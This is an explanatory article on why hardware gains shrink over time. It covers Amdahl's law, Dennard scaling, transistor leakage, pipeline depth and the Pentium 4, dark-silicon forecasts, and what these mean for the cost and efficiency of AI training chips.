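# Diminishing returns in computer hardware: why successive gains shrink, and what that means for AI training chips

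## What hardware gains are, and how they can shrink

Computer hardware improves when a machine does the same calculation in less time, with less energy or for less money. Engineers have achieved this with smaller switches, faster clocks, circuits built for a single task, numbers stored in fewer bits, and shorter wires. With most of these methods, the early steps bring large gains and later steps bring small ones, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. This matters for artificial intelligence because training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the price and power draw of chips determine how much of it a developer can afford.

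### From the switch to the training run

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a modern AI chip holds tens of billions or more. A handful of transistors form a logic gate, which combines ones and zeros by a fixed rule, and many gates form a circuit that multiplies two numbers. A clock signal keeps all these circuits in step. One clock cycle is one tick of that signal, which usually lasts between half a billionth and a billionth of a second in an AI chip.

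The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one multiplication or addition of numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number done per second. A chip's peak performance is the highest rate that its specification allows:

$$\text{peak FLOP/s} = \text{arithmetic units} \times \text{FLOP per unit per cycle} \times \text{cycles per second}$$

A chip with 250,000 units, each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second, has a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. That is roughly the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H100, the example used below.

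A chip's peak speed depends on the number format and on whether the chip can skip zeros, so comparing peaks means little unless both match. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), listed the H100 at $10^{15}$ operations per second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers. Both figures double again for "sparse" calculations, in which half of the values in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip. Ordinary training is dense, which means it doesn't get this speedup, so *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves Nvidia's specified peak of $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips before using it as a yardstick.

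Real workloads also fall short of the peak, because arithmetic units wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share that a workload does obtain. For model training the usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines as

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP required per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}$$

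where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The numerator counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, so a program that repeats calculations to save memory gets no credit for the repeats. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running, and 18% once restarts count, on Nvidia B300 chips with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. In useful work per chip that is about 400 trillion FLOP/s for Llama and 470 trillion for Beam. The peak more than doubled between the two chips, and the useful rate rose by a fifth. The two models have different designs, so this is no fair test of the chips, but it does show how far a specification can stand from the work done.

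Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, or equivalently FLOP/s per watt, since one watt is one joule per second. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that the H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, based on its power draw of 700 watts.

Price-performance is peak performance per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. Published series differ in what they count. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic, which modern training mostly avoids, and leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't score higher just by using shorter numbers. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and, by Epoch's measure,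 delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar.

Suppose a training run needs $10^{25}$ FLOP. On chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, it takes 25 billion chip-seconds, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. At 20% utilisation it takes 58 days, which doubles the hardware cost of the run. Energy efficiency determines how much energy the run uses, and price-performance determines what the 10,000 chips cost.

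All of this affects developers because demand for computation is growing much faster than hardware is improving. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown roughly 1.4-fold a year. Power has also become a constraint, since the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt. A site with a fixed power supply can do more computation only through more operations per joule or better utilisation.

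### Gains multiply

Hardware gains multiply, so they should be compared by ratio. If a new circuit doubles the work done per joule and a new manufacturing process raises it by another 50%, the two together triple it. Comparing gains in percentage points is misleading. A ten-point rise in utilisation makes training 1.5 times as fast if it starts from 20%, but only 1.17 times as fast if it starts from 60%.

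Dally described a thousandfold rise in the performance of single Nvidia chips over ten years as a product of this kind, with factors of 16 from number formats, 12.5 from instructions that do more arithmetic at once, 2.5 from manufacturing and 2 from sparsity. Manufacturing therefore supplied only 1.3 of the ten doublings. The thousandfold figure is for peak performance, though, and part of it comes from counting operations on shorter numbers, and operations skipped because of zeros, as full operations.

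Bitcoin-mining chips, which repeat a single fixed calculation, had almost the opposite history. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff split a 510-fold gain in mining speed per unit of chip area into a factor of 307 from better transistors and 1.7 from better design, so transistors account for more than eight of the nine doublings. Overall growth can therefore come from very different mixes of causes, and the mix affects future gains.

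### Amdahl's law

The simplest reason for shrinking gains is that an improvement usually touches only part of a machine's cost. Let the total cost of a task be 1, in time, energy or money. An engineer takes a part that accounts for a fraction $p$ of it and makes that part $s$ times cheaper. The rest still costs $1-p$, the improved part now costs $p/s$, and the whole improves by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

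However large $s$ becomes, the result never exceeds $1/(1-p)$. This is Amdahl's law, after the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl.

The 1967 paper behind Amdahl's law, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, makes the argument in words, without a formula. Amdahl was arguing against machines built from many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were "housekeeping", the management of data, which had to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors shared the remaining work. The lower figure matches the formula, which gives a ceiling of $1/0.2$, or five, when 20% of the work cannot be sped up.

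Suppose a chip uses 50 units of energy on moving data, 30 on control (fetching and interpreting instructions) and 20 on arithmetic. Its designers halve the control energy three times and then, unrealistically, eliminate it.

| Energy for control | Total energy | Gain over the previous step | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 85 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 7.5 | 77.5 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
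| 3.75 | 73.75 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 70 | 1.05 | 1.43 |

Each halving improves the control circuits by the same factor, but the chip as a whole benefits less each time because control is a smaller share of what remains. That share falls from 30% to 18% after one halving and to 10% after two.

The gains shrink only while the designers keep working on control. If they halve data movement after the third halving of control, the total falls from 73.75 to 48.75, a gain of 1.51. Halving data movement at the start would have given a gain of 1.33. Progress on one part raises the value of progress on the others, so under Amdahl's law returns fall steadily only when engineers keep improving the same part or happen to make the most rewarding improvements first.

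*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) applies Amdahl's law to the energy use of real systems. Special-purpose circuits can be 10 to 1,000 times as efficient as a general processor at the task they are built for. But memory uses well over half of the power in ordinary computers, so improving the calculating circuits alone makes the whole system less than twice as efficient. If memory used exactly half the power and the calculating circuits used the rest, making those circuits 10 times as efficient would make the system 1.82 times as efficient, and making them 1,000 times as efficient would raise that only to just under 2.

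The same arithmetic applies to cost. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* compares an H100's 2023 price of 30,000 dollars with about 3,000 dollars of electricity over five years. If energy prices and energy efficiency stayed the same, even free chips would only reduce the cost of computation to one-eleventh. The chip makes up most of the total cost today, but energy efficiency will matter more as chips get cheaper.

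### Removing waste and moving the limit

Control energy in the example is waste, in the sense that the answer would be the same without it. Waste can't fall below zero, so the gain from removing it has a limit that we can calculate in advance.

Nvidia has already removed most of the energy overhead of handling instructions on its chips. Dally estimated that fetching and decoding an instruction, along with its operands, took about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic in a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add. Nvidia then introduced instructions that perform many operations at once, and the overhead fell to 5 times the arithmetic, then to 22% of it and finally to 16%. If the arithmetic counts as 1, total energy fell from 21 to 6 to 1.22 to 1.16, which are reductions by factors of 3.5, 4.9 and 1.05. Eliminating the remaining overhead would reduce the total by at most another factor of 1.16.

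A better transistor, by contrast, can reduce the energy of every operation. If it halves that energy, the example chip goes from 100 units to 50, and the floor that designers would reach by removing all control energy drops from 70 to 35. The improvement applies to all of the chip's energy use, so $p$ equals 1 and Amdahl's law sets no limit on the gain. Physics still does, but that limit is further away and much harder to calculate. Real transistor improvements also save less than this example suggests, because a smaller transistor does little to reduce the energy used by the long wires that carry data across a chip.

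Which work is necessary and which is waste depends on how one describes the task. Pedram and colleagues point out that reordering a matrix multiplication, so that the chip reuses numbers it already holds, removes much of the traffic to external memory. The result is the same, but moving data takes fewer than the 50 units that look unavoidable when the program is fixed. Any estimate of the remaining waste therefore assumes a particular algorithm, and can prove too low if someone finds a better one.

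### Three claims that people confuse

People who say that hardware has "hit diminishing returns" may mean that one kind of optimisation gives less than it used to, that hardware as a whole is improving more slowly, or that it has stopped improving. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Overall progress can stay steady while the gains from one method shrink. Suppose the control work above yields factors of 1.18, 1.10 and 1.05 in successive years, while a younger method yields 1.10, 1.18 and 1.24. The product is about 1.30 every year. Something like this happened after clock frequencies stopped climbing in the mid-2000s and designers used their transistors for parallel circuits instead.

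Hardware can still improve a lot when progress slows. If performance doubles every two years, it improves 32-fold in a decade. If doubling takes three years instead, it still improves about tenfold.

Gains can shrink forever without their total hitting a ceiling. Successive improvements of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 multiply to 5, and if the pattern continues, the total after $n$ steps is $n+1$, which grows without limit. The control savings also shrink, but their total never exceeds 1.43. To tell which case applies, one has to know what the method is using up, because a list of falling gains is consistent with both.

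Short records can also mislead. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips bought each quarter rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which brought the average from 2023 through the end of 2025 to 49% a year. An observer in mid-2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress had plateaued. The 49% average may also mislead, because it is based on peak specifications and a period that ends with a jump.

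The case for continued progress rests on a weak assumption, that new sources of gain will keep turning up. Amdahl made that assumption in 1967. He admitted that it was hard to foresee how engineers would get past the next bottleneck in a single processor, but noted that they had got past all the earlier ones. Fuchs and Wentzlaff are less hopeful because the sources of gain depend on one another. Designers of specialised chips need extra transistors, and there are only so many good ways to arrange a fixed number of them. If the number of transistors available stops growing, Fuchs and Wentzlaff expect the returns from specialisation to dwindle too, so two factors that have been multiplying each other could shrink together.

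## Clock frequency and the turn to many cores

Until about 2004, a faster clock was the simplest way to speed up a program. The same circuits went through the same steps in less time, and nobody had to rewrite the software. The table gives clock rates for Intel's leading desktop processors, in megahertz (MHz, millions of ticks per second) and gigahertz (GHz, billions).

| Year | Clock rate |
|---|---|
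| 1985 | 16 MHz |
| 1990 | 33 MHz |
| 1994 | 100 MHz |
| 1998 | 450 MHz |
| 2000 | 1 GHz |
| 2002 | 2 GHz |
| 2004 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2024 | 6.2 GHz, in short bursts |
| 2026 | about 6 GHz, in short bursts |

*The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4* (Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues) traces the 60-fold rise in clock rates from 1990 to 2002 to two causes. Smaller transistors, which switch faster, contributed a factor of about 8, and designers gained another factor of about 7 by having circuits do less work in each clock cycle. Together these raised clock rates by about 40% a year. Both sources ran out at around the same time, for largely separate reasons, and in the twenty years after 2004 clock rates rose by a factor of only 1.6 in total.

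### Dennard scaling

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published the rule that let engineers make smaller transistors run faster without overheating. If engineers reduce a transistor's voltages in proportion to its dimensions, the electric fields inside it stay the same, and it keeps working as before. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) calls the 1974 paper a classic.

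To see what this does to power, start with the energy of one switching event. The input of a transistor behaves like a small capacitor, a store of charge with capacitance $C$. Charging it to voltage $V$ takes energy $CV^2$ from the supply. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame show where the energy goes: half turns to heat during charging, and the other half turns to heat when the capacitor discharges. A transistor that goes through this cycle $f$ times a second therefore uses power

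$$P = CV^2 f$$

Real transistors don't switch on every tick, so engineers multiply the formula by the fraction of ticks on which they do. That fraction doesn't affect the scaling argument.

Now divide every length, and the voltage, by a factor $k$. The consequences follow one after another:

- The transistor's area is length times width, so it falls by $k^2$.
- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. Area falls by $k^2$ and thickness by $k$, so capacitance falls by $k$.
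- The time to switch is the charge to be moved, $CV$, divided by the current. The charge falls by $k^2$ and the current by $k$, so the switching time falls by $k$ and the frequency can rise by $k$.

Putting these into the power formula gives

$$P' = \frac{C}{k}\left(\frac{V}{k}\right)^2 (kf) = \frac{P}{k^2}$$

Each transistor uses $1/k^2$ as much power and area, so the power per unit of area stays constant. A typical manufacturing generation had $k$ of about 1.4. A chip of the same size then holds twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, so it does 2.8 times as much switching with no more power or cooling than its predecessor. Five such generations would increase switching by a factor of about 180.

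The result depends heavily on the voltage, which enters the formula squared. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else changes as before, the power per transistor is

$$P' = \frac{C}{k}\,V^2\,(kf) = P$$

The transistor has shrunk but uses as much power as before. Power density therefore rises by a factor of $k^2$, doubling every generation, so after four generations the same area gives off 16 times as much heat.

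Holding the clock frequency constant as well helps only partly, because power per transistor then falls by a factor of $k$ while the number of transistors per unit of area rises by $k^2$. Power density therefore still grows by 40% per generation. A designer who can't remove any more heat must leave some transistors idle, make them switch less often, or build a smaller chip.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

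Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 volt in the mid-2000s. They have fallen very little since, because transistors leak current.

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its input passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. Below that level it should carry no current, but some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over the barrier. Their number depends exponentially on the height of the barrier, so the leakage current follows

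$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_{\text{th}}/S}, \qquad S \geq \frac{k_B T}{q}\ln 10$$

where $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold voltage, $T$ the absolute temperature, $q$ the charge of an electron and $k_B$ Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature the smallest possible $S$ is about 60 millivolts. Every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold therefore multiplies the leakage by ten, even in an ideal transistor. At 85°C, a realistic temperature for a busy chip, the ideal figure is 71 millivolts, and real transistors do somewhat worse.

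In a chip with a 1-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, one more Dennard step would lower these to about 0.71 and 0.21 volts. The 86-millivolt drop in threshold would make each transistor leak about 27 times as much, and the chip would have twice as many transistors. The designer could instead lower only the supply and leave the threshold at 0.3 volts. But the current a transistor delivers depends on the gap between the two voltages, which would shrink from 0.7 to 0.41 volts, so the chip would lose much of the speed that the smaller transistors were supposed to bring.

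Leakage had always grown in this way, but while thresholds were high it was so small that even a thousandfold increase left it small. By the early 2000s it accounted for a substantial part of a processor's power. Unlike switching current, leakage current flows even when a circuit is idle. Better manufacturing can bring $S$ closer to the ideal value, but no transistor that works by letting electrons over a thermal barrier can improve on it.

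### Shorter steps

The other source of clock speed was the pipeline. To carry out an instruction, a processor fetches it, decodes it, reads the numbers it needs, calculates, and stores the result. A pipelined processor divides this work into stages, like stations on an assembly line, with a different instruction at each. Each clock tick must be long enough for the slowest stage to finish, so using more and shorter stages allows a faster clock. Intel's 486, from 1989, had five stages and more than 50 gate delays in each tick, according to Lebeck's university lecture notes, *Pipelining*.

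Latches are small circuits between stages that hold intermediate results until the next tick. They take time to work, and the clock signal reaches different parts of a chip at slightly different moments. Hrishikesh and colleagues measured these delays in units of FO4, the time that an inverter (the simplest logic gate) takes to drive four copies of itself. One FO4 is about 36 trillionths of a second in the 100-nanometre technology they studied. They put the latch delay at 1 FO4 and variations in the clock signal at 0.8, so the two add 1.8 FO4 to every stage, however little work it does.

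Halving the useful work per stage from 16 to 8 FO4 shortens the tick from 17.8 to 9.8 FO4, which makes the clock 1.82 times as fast. Halving it again speeds up the clock by a further factor of 1.69, and a third halving by 1.53. This is the Amdahl pattern from the previous section, with the latches as the part that doesn't improve.

A faster clock also helps less in a deeper pipeline. Programs contain many branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result the processor hasn't calculated yet. The processor predicts which way the branch will go and keeps working. If it discovers near the end of the pipeline that the prediction was wrong, it has to discard everything behind the branch and refill the pipeline. Other instructions have to wait for numbers from memory or from an earlier calculation. These interruptions last more clock ticks when the pipeline has more stages.

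Hartstein and Puzak (2002), in *The optimum pipeline depth for a microprocessor*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Let $t_p$ be the total time that the logic needs for one instruction, $t_o$ the overhead per stage and $p$ the number of stages. One tick then lasts $t_o + t_p/p$. If the processor can complete $\alpha$ instructions per tick when nothing interrupts it, if interruptions occur $h$ times per instruction, and if each one wastes a fraction $\gamma$ of the time needed to pass through the whole pipeline, the average time per instruction is

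$$\tau = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(t_o + \frac{t_p}{p}\right) + \gamma h\,(p\,t_o + t_p)$$

More stages reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when

$$p^2 = \frac{t_p}{\alpha\,\gamma\,h\,t_o}$$

The best pipeline length increases as interruptions become rarer and decreases as the processor handles more instructions at once. Hartstein and Puzak compared the theory with simulations of 35 applications.

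To show the shape of the curve, this example uses invented values of a plausible size: 120 FO4 of logic, 2 FO4 of overhead per stage, two instructions per clock cycle, and 15 interruptions per 100 instructions, each of which wastes 40% of the time an instruction takes to pass through the pipeline.

| Stages | Length of a tick (FO4) | Clock rate, relative | Time per instruction (FO4) | Speed, relative |
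|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 1.00 | 20.8 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 14 | 1.86 | 15.4 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 8 | 3.25 | 13.6 | 1.53 |
| 40 | 5 | 5.20 | 14.5 | 1.43 |

Doubling the number of pipeline stages makes the processor 35% faster the first time and 13% faster the second. Going from 20 to 40 stages makes it 6% slower, even though the clock rate rises by 60%. Unlike removing waste, adding stages helps only up to a point, after which it reduces performance.

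### Three studies from 2002

Hrishikesh and colleagues looked for the optimum by simulating a processor resembling the Alpha 21264, a fast chip of the late 1990s. They varied the useful work per stage from 2 to 16 FO4 and ran 500 million instructions from each of a set of standard test programs. In the simplest version of the processor, cutting the work per stage from 10 to 6 FO4 raised the clock rate by 50% but performance by only 9%. Even with all overhead removed from the model, cutting the work per stage from 8 to 4 FO4 doubled the clock rate but made integer programs only 18% faster.

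For integer programs, the best stage held 6 FO4 of useful work, or 7.8 with overhead, which corresponds to 3.6 GHz in 100-nanometre technology. Scientific programs that work through large tables of numbers have fewer interruptions, and their optimum was 4.8 GHz. Intel's chips had gone from 84 FO4 per tick in 1990 to 12 in 2002, so they had already made most of the possible reduction. Hrishikesh and colleagues concluded that deeper pipelines could at best double the speed of integer programs. Even that estimate was optimistic, because the simulations assumed that designers could divide every part of a processor into as many stages as they liked.

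The optimum depends on how fast the memory is. An earlier study of the Cray-1S, a supercomputer without caches (small, fast memories on the chip), had placed it at the equivalent of 10.9 FO4 of work per stage for ordinary code. When Hrishikesh and colleagues gave their modern processor the Cray's slow memory, the optimum rose to 11 FO4. Caches had made deeper pipelines worthwhile by shortening interruptions.

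*Increasing Processor Performance by Implementing Deeper Pipelines*, by Sprangle and Carmean at Intel, was more optimistic. They studied a processor like the company's Pentium 4 and argued that deeper pipelines could keep raising performance, given better branch prediction and larger caches. They also named wrongly predicted branches as the largest single source of lost performance in a longer pipeline, whereas Hrishikesh and colleagues had found them the least harmful of the three kinds of delay they tested. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method. Hrishikesh and colleagues lengthened each kind of delay by the same number of ticks, but in a real design the delay from a wrong guess spans much of the pipeline, so it grows more than the others when designers add stages everywhere.

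Despite these differences, the three studies put the best tick for performance at roughly 8 to 10 FO4, overhead included. None of them accounted for power. A deeper pipeline needs more latches, which use energy on every tick, and a faster clock makes them switch more often. *Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance*, also from 2002, included power and found the best tick to be around 18 FO4. In the 100-nanometre technology of Hrishikesh and colleagues, that would mean about 1.5 GHz instead of the 3.6 GHz that was best for performance alone. Intel's clock rates had already passed the new optimum by the time power became the binding limit.

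### The Pentium 4 and the end of Tejas

Intel designed the Pentium 4 for clock speed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's New Pentium 4 Processor* reported 20 pipeline stages at its launch in 2000, compared with 10 in the Pentium III and 11 in AMD's rival Athlon. The new chip launched at 1.4 GHz and above, while the fastest Pentium III ran at 1.13 GHz, according to AnandTech's *Hyper Pipelined Technology*. To limit the time lost to mispredicted branches, Intel gave the Pentium 4 a better branch predictor, which it claimed would eliminate a third of the Pentium III's mispredictions.

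The strategy also had a commercial side, because buyers saw only the clock rate on the label. A processor's speed is its clock rate times the number of instructions it completes per cycle, but Lebeck told his students that Intel had persuaded people to pay for clock rate alone.

In early 2004 Intel released Prescott, a new version of the Pentium 4 that stretched the pipeline from 20 stages to 31. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's New Weapon* noted that simpler stages allowed higher clock speeds but made the processor more vulnerable to misprediction, which was one reason for its larger caches. As a rough estimate, if one instruction in a hundred is a wrongly predicted branch, and each forces a full refill of the pipeline, then 100 instructions that would otherwise take 100 ticks take 120 with 20 stages and 131 with 31. The longer pipeline therefore needs a clock about 9% faster to match the shorter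 one's performance.

Prescott never reached the clock speeds that would have justified its design. Its faster versions drew more than 100 watts, and it topped out at 3.8 GHz. By the conversion that Hrishikesh and colleagues used, 3.8 GHz in Prescott's 90-nanometre technology corresponds to a clock cycle of about 8 FO4, almost exactly their optimum. The true figure was higher, because Intel's transistor gates were shorter and faster than the name of the technology implied. Shorter cycles might therefore have improved performance somewhat, but the chip had no power to spare for them.

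In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to Prescott, along with Jayhawk, a related server chip. Historians of computing usually date the end of frequency scaling to that decision. Transistors were still shrinking on schedule, and Intel began using them to put two processors on one chip instead of to raise clock frequency. The Core 2 line, which replaced the Pentium 4 in 2006, had a pipeline of about 14 stages.

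### More cores

A core is a complete processor, able to run a program by itself. Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core while using about the same power. A slower transistor can work at a lower voltage, so within a certain range voltage and frequency fall together, and by the power formula, power falls roughly with the cube of frequency. Two cores at 80% of the original speed use about as much power as one core at full speed ($2 \times 0.8^3 = 1.02$) and can do 1.6 times as much work.

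Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, found a similar trade-off in commercial processors. They plotted power against performance for 20 Intel and AMD chips built in 45-nanometre technology and fitted a curve through the most efficient ones. On that curve, a core that scores 40 on a standard speed test needs about 30 watts, while two cores that each score 20 need 19 watts in total.

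Core counts rose quickly at first. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues listed Intel's move from a dual-core Pentium in the middle of the decade to a four-core Core 2 and a six-core i7 by about 2010, and researchers began planning for chips with 100 or 1,000 cores. But a second core does not speed up a program that runs as a single sequence of steps, and Amdahl's law limits the gain for one that is only partly parallel. Designers could also slow each core and lower its voltage only once, because leakage and the threshold voltage limited how low it could go. After that, doubling the number of cores again required more power.

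### The forecast of 2011

If the number of cores and performance both doubled with each of the next five manufacturing generations, processors in 2024 would be 32 times as fast as those of 2008. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues combined three models to see whether that was possible.

Their transistor model projected speed and power from 45-nanometre to 8-nanometre technology in two versions. One used the industry's official roadmap, ITRS, in which frequency rose 3.85-fold and voltage fell by 38%. The other was more conservative, with frequency rising by only 34% and voltage falling by 16%. Under Dennard's rule, voltage would have fallen by 82% over the same span.

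For single cores, they used the efficiency curves described above and a matching curve for chip area. The last model estimated how fast a chip with many such cores would run the programs in PARSEC, a set of 12 parallel applications that includes video compression, financial pricing and fluid simulation. It covered chips with a few powerful cores, like ordinary processors, chips with many simple cores, like graphics processors (GPUs), and chips with a mix of large and small cores.

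All the chips had to fit within 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the budget of four cores of Nehalem, Intel's design from 2008. For cores of performance $q$, with area $A(q)$ and power $P(q)$, the number that fits is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{111\text{ mm}^2}{A(q)},\ \frac{125\text{ W}}{P(q)}\right)$$

The researchers tried 100 different core designs and kept adding cores until they ran out of area or power, or until extra cores brought too little benefit. They counted the unused area as dark silicon. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, the paper's lead author defines dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power constraints.

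In one of the paper's examples, a core from an Intel laptop chip would take up 0.71 square millimetres and use 1.88 watts if it were shrunk to 8 nanometres as the official roadmap projects. The available area has room for 156 of these cores, but the power budget supports only about 67. They would cover 43% of the area and leave the other 57% dark.

| | Official roadmap | Conservative projection |
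|---|---|---|
| Target after five generations | 32 | 32 |
| Average speed-up, processor-like chips | 7.9 | 3.5–3.7 |
| Average speed-up, GPU-like chips | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Upper bound for almost fully parallel programs | 59 | 11.3 |

The speed-ups are relative to a four-core Nehalem. The "nearly 24-fold gap" in the abstract is the difference between the target of 32 and 7.9; as a ratio, the shortfall is a factor of four. On the official roadmap, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought the roadmap was much too optimistic and the conservative projection was closer to recent history.

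Power and a lack of parallel work both limited the gains. When the researchers raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold because they had too little parallel work. When they kept the power limit but made the programs 99% parallel, most gained only about 15-fold. Much of the "dark" area in the forecast was therefore silicon that the software couldn't have used even if the chip could power it. This use of "dark" is broader than the definition in the interview, and the difference matters for the forecast because a different kind of program can remove one of the two limits.

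*Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) was an early objection to the forecast. Based on the power formula, one way to avoid dark silicon may be to run all the cores slowly instead of running some at full speed and switching off the rest. The forecast had partly allowed for this, since its 100 designs included slow, low-power cores, down to the level of Intel's Atom chips for small laptops. Slowing a core also saves much less power once its voltage can't fall further.

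### How the forecast fared for ordinary programs

A strict test would run the PARSEC programs on a 2024 chip with the area and power used in the forecast. A rougher test can use the specifications of actual chips.

Intel's leading desktop processor of late 2024, the Core Ultra 9 285K, has a base power of 125 watts, close to the 130 watts of the fastest Nehalem. It has 24 cores, six times as many, of which 16 are small, energy-efficient ones. Its large cores have a base frequency of 3.7 GHz and reach 5.7 GHz in bursts, against 3.2 GHz for Nehalem, so frequency rose 1.2-fold sustained or 1.8-fold at the peak. The conservative projection of 1.34 was about right. The official roadmap's 3.85 was far off, and would have put the laptop core in the example above at nearly 12 GHz.

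Six times the cores at 1.8 times the clock rate gives a speedup of about 11. To reach 32, each core would have to do three times as much work per clock cycle as a Nehalem core while running at its burst speed, which the chip can't sustain on all cores within 125 watts. Core designs have improved considerably, but probably not enough to close that gap, even for a perfectly parallel program. A program that is 75% parallel, like the least parallel one in PARSEC, can't run more than four times as fast as it would on one core, however many cores are added. The forecast was right on its main point, that adding cores would not restore the old rate of progress for ordinary software.

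The dark-silicon shares are harder to judge. Manufacturers fill the area they would otherwise have to leave off with caches, which use little power for their size, and with specialized circuits that run only occasionally. They also let a chip run a few cores fast or all of them slowly. The power limit causes the gap between 3.7 and 5.7 GHz, but this gap reflects cores running slower more than cores switched off, so one can't simply look up a dark-silicon percentage for 2024 and compare it with 50%.

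### Why neural-network training escaped

GPUs followed a different course. Nvidia's Fermi generation, on sale when the forecast appeared, had up to 512 cores. Nvidia calls a single arithmetic unit a core, so these are far simpler than Intel's. In the Tesla M2090 of 2011, they ran at 1.3 GHz and could perform at most 1.33 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The H100 of 2022 has 16,896 cores running at just under 2 GHz, and its peak is 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, not counting the special matrix circuits that AI programs mostly use. Of this 50-fold gain in 11 years, a factor of 33 came from more cores and 1.5 from the faster clock.

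The forecast was for GPU-like chips to speed up only 2.7-fold by 2024, even on the optimistic roadmap. Most of the difference comes from the programs. The 2.7 is an average over the PARSEC benchmarks, many of which have long stretches that only one core can work on, and simple cores are slow at those. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied their method to ray tracing, a graphics technique that follows each ray of light separately, they found that the best chip at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and was only 8% dark.

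Training a neural network resembles ray tracing in this respect. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a separate sum. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices produces 67 million entries that can be computed independently. By Amdahl's law, 4,864 cores speed up a program that is 75% parallel by a factor of 4, one that is 99% parallel by a factor of 98, and one that is 99.99% parallel by a factor of almost 3,300.

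This kind of work also avoids the problems that ended the rapid rise in clock speeds. Matrix multiplication has few branches to predict, so it has little need for elaborate prediction circuits. When one group of calculations has to wait for memory, a GPU switches to another group that is ready. With thousands of independent calculations available, no single one has to finish quickly, so designers can choose the clock rate that gives the most work per joule. AI chips therefore run at much lower clock rates than desktop processors.

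GPUs did not escape the power limit. The forecast held power at 125 watts, with a note that the power of real GPUs had been creeping up, and it kept rising, from about 225 watts for the M2090 to 700 for the H100. The 50-fold gain in 32-bit arithmetic is therefore about 16-fold per watt. For almost fully parallel programs, the forecast put the maximum speed-up at fixed power at 11.3 on the conservative projection and 59 on the official roadmap. The starting points differ, and the GPU figure compares peak rates rather than measured speed-ups, but 16 falls between those two limits. The forecast of what transistors could deliver per watt was therefore reasonable for parallel work. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the 50-fold gain came from supplying more electricity.

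The model also left out specialised circuits and assumed that the arithmetic would stay the same. Most of the thousandfold gain Dally described for Nvidia's chips came from specialised circuits and changes to the arithmetic. Because the clock rate has barely changed, nearly all progress in AI chips since 2011 has had to come from doing more in each clock cycle, which depends first on how many transistors fit on the chip.

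## Smaller transistors and tighter cell layouts

Transistor density kept rising after clock frequency stalled. Intel's Prescott of 2004 had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres, or 1.1 million per square millimetre. Nvidia's Tesla M2090 of 2011 had about 5.8 million per square millimetre, and its H100 of 2022 has 98 million. Density rose 88-fold in 18 years, or 28% a year. Between the two Nvidia chips, the number of transistors rose 27-fold, because density rose 17-fold and chip area 1.6-fold. The added transistors allowed most of the 33-fold rise in cores.

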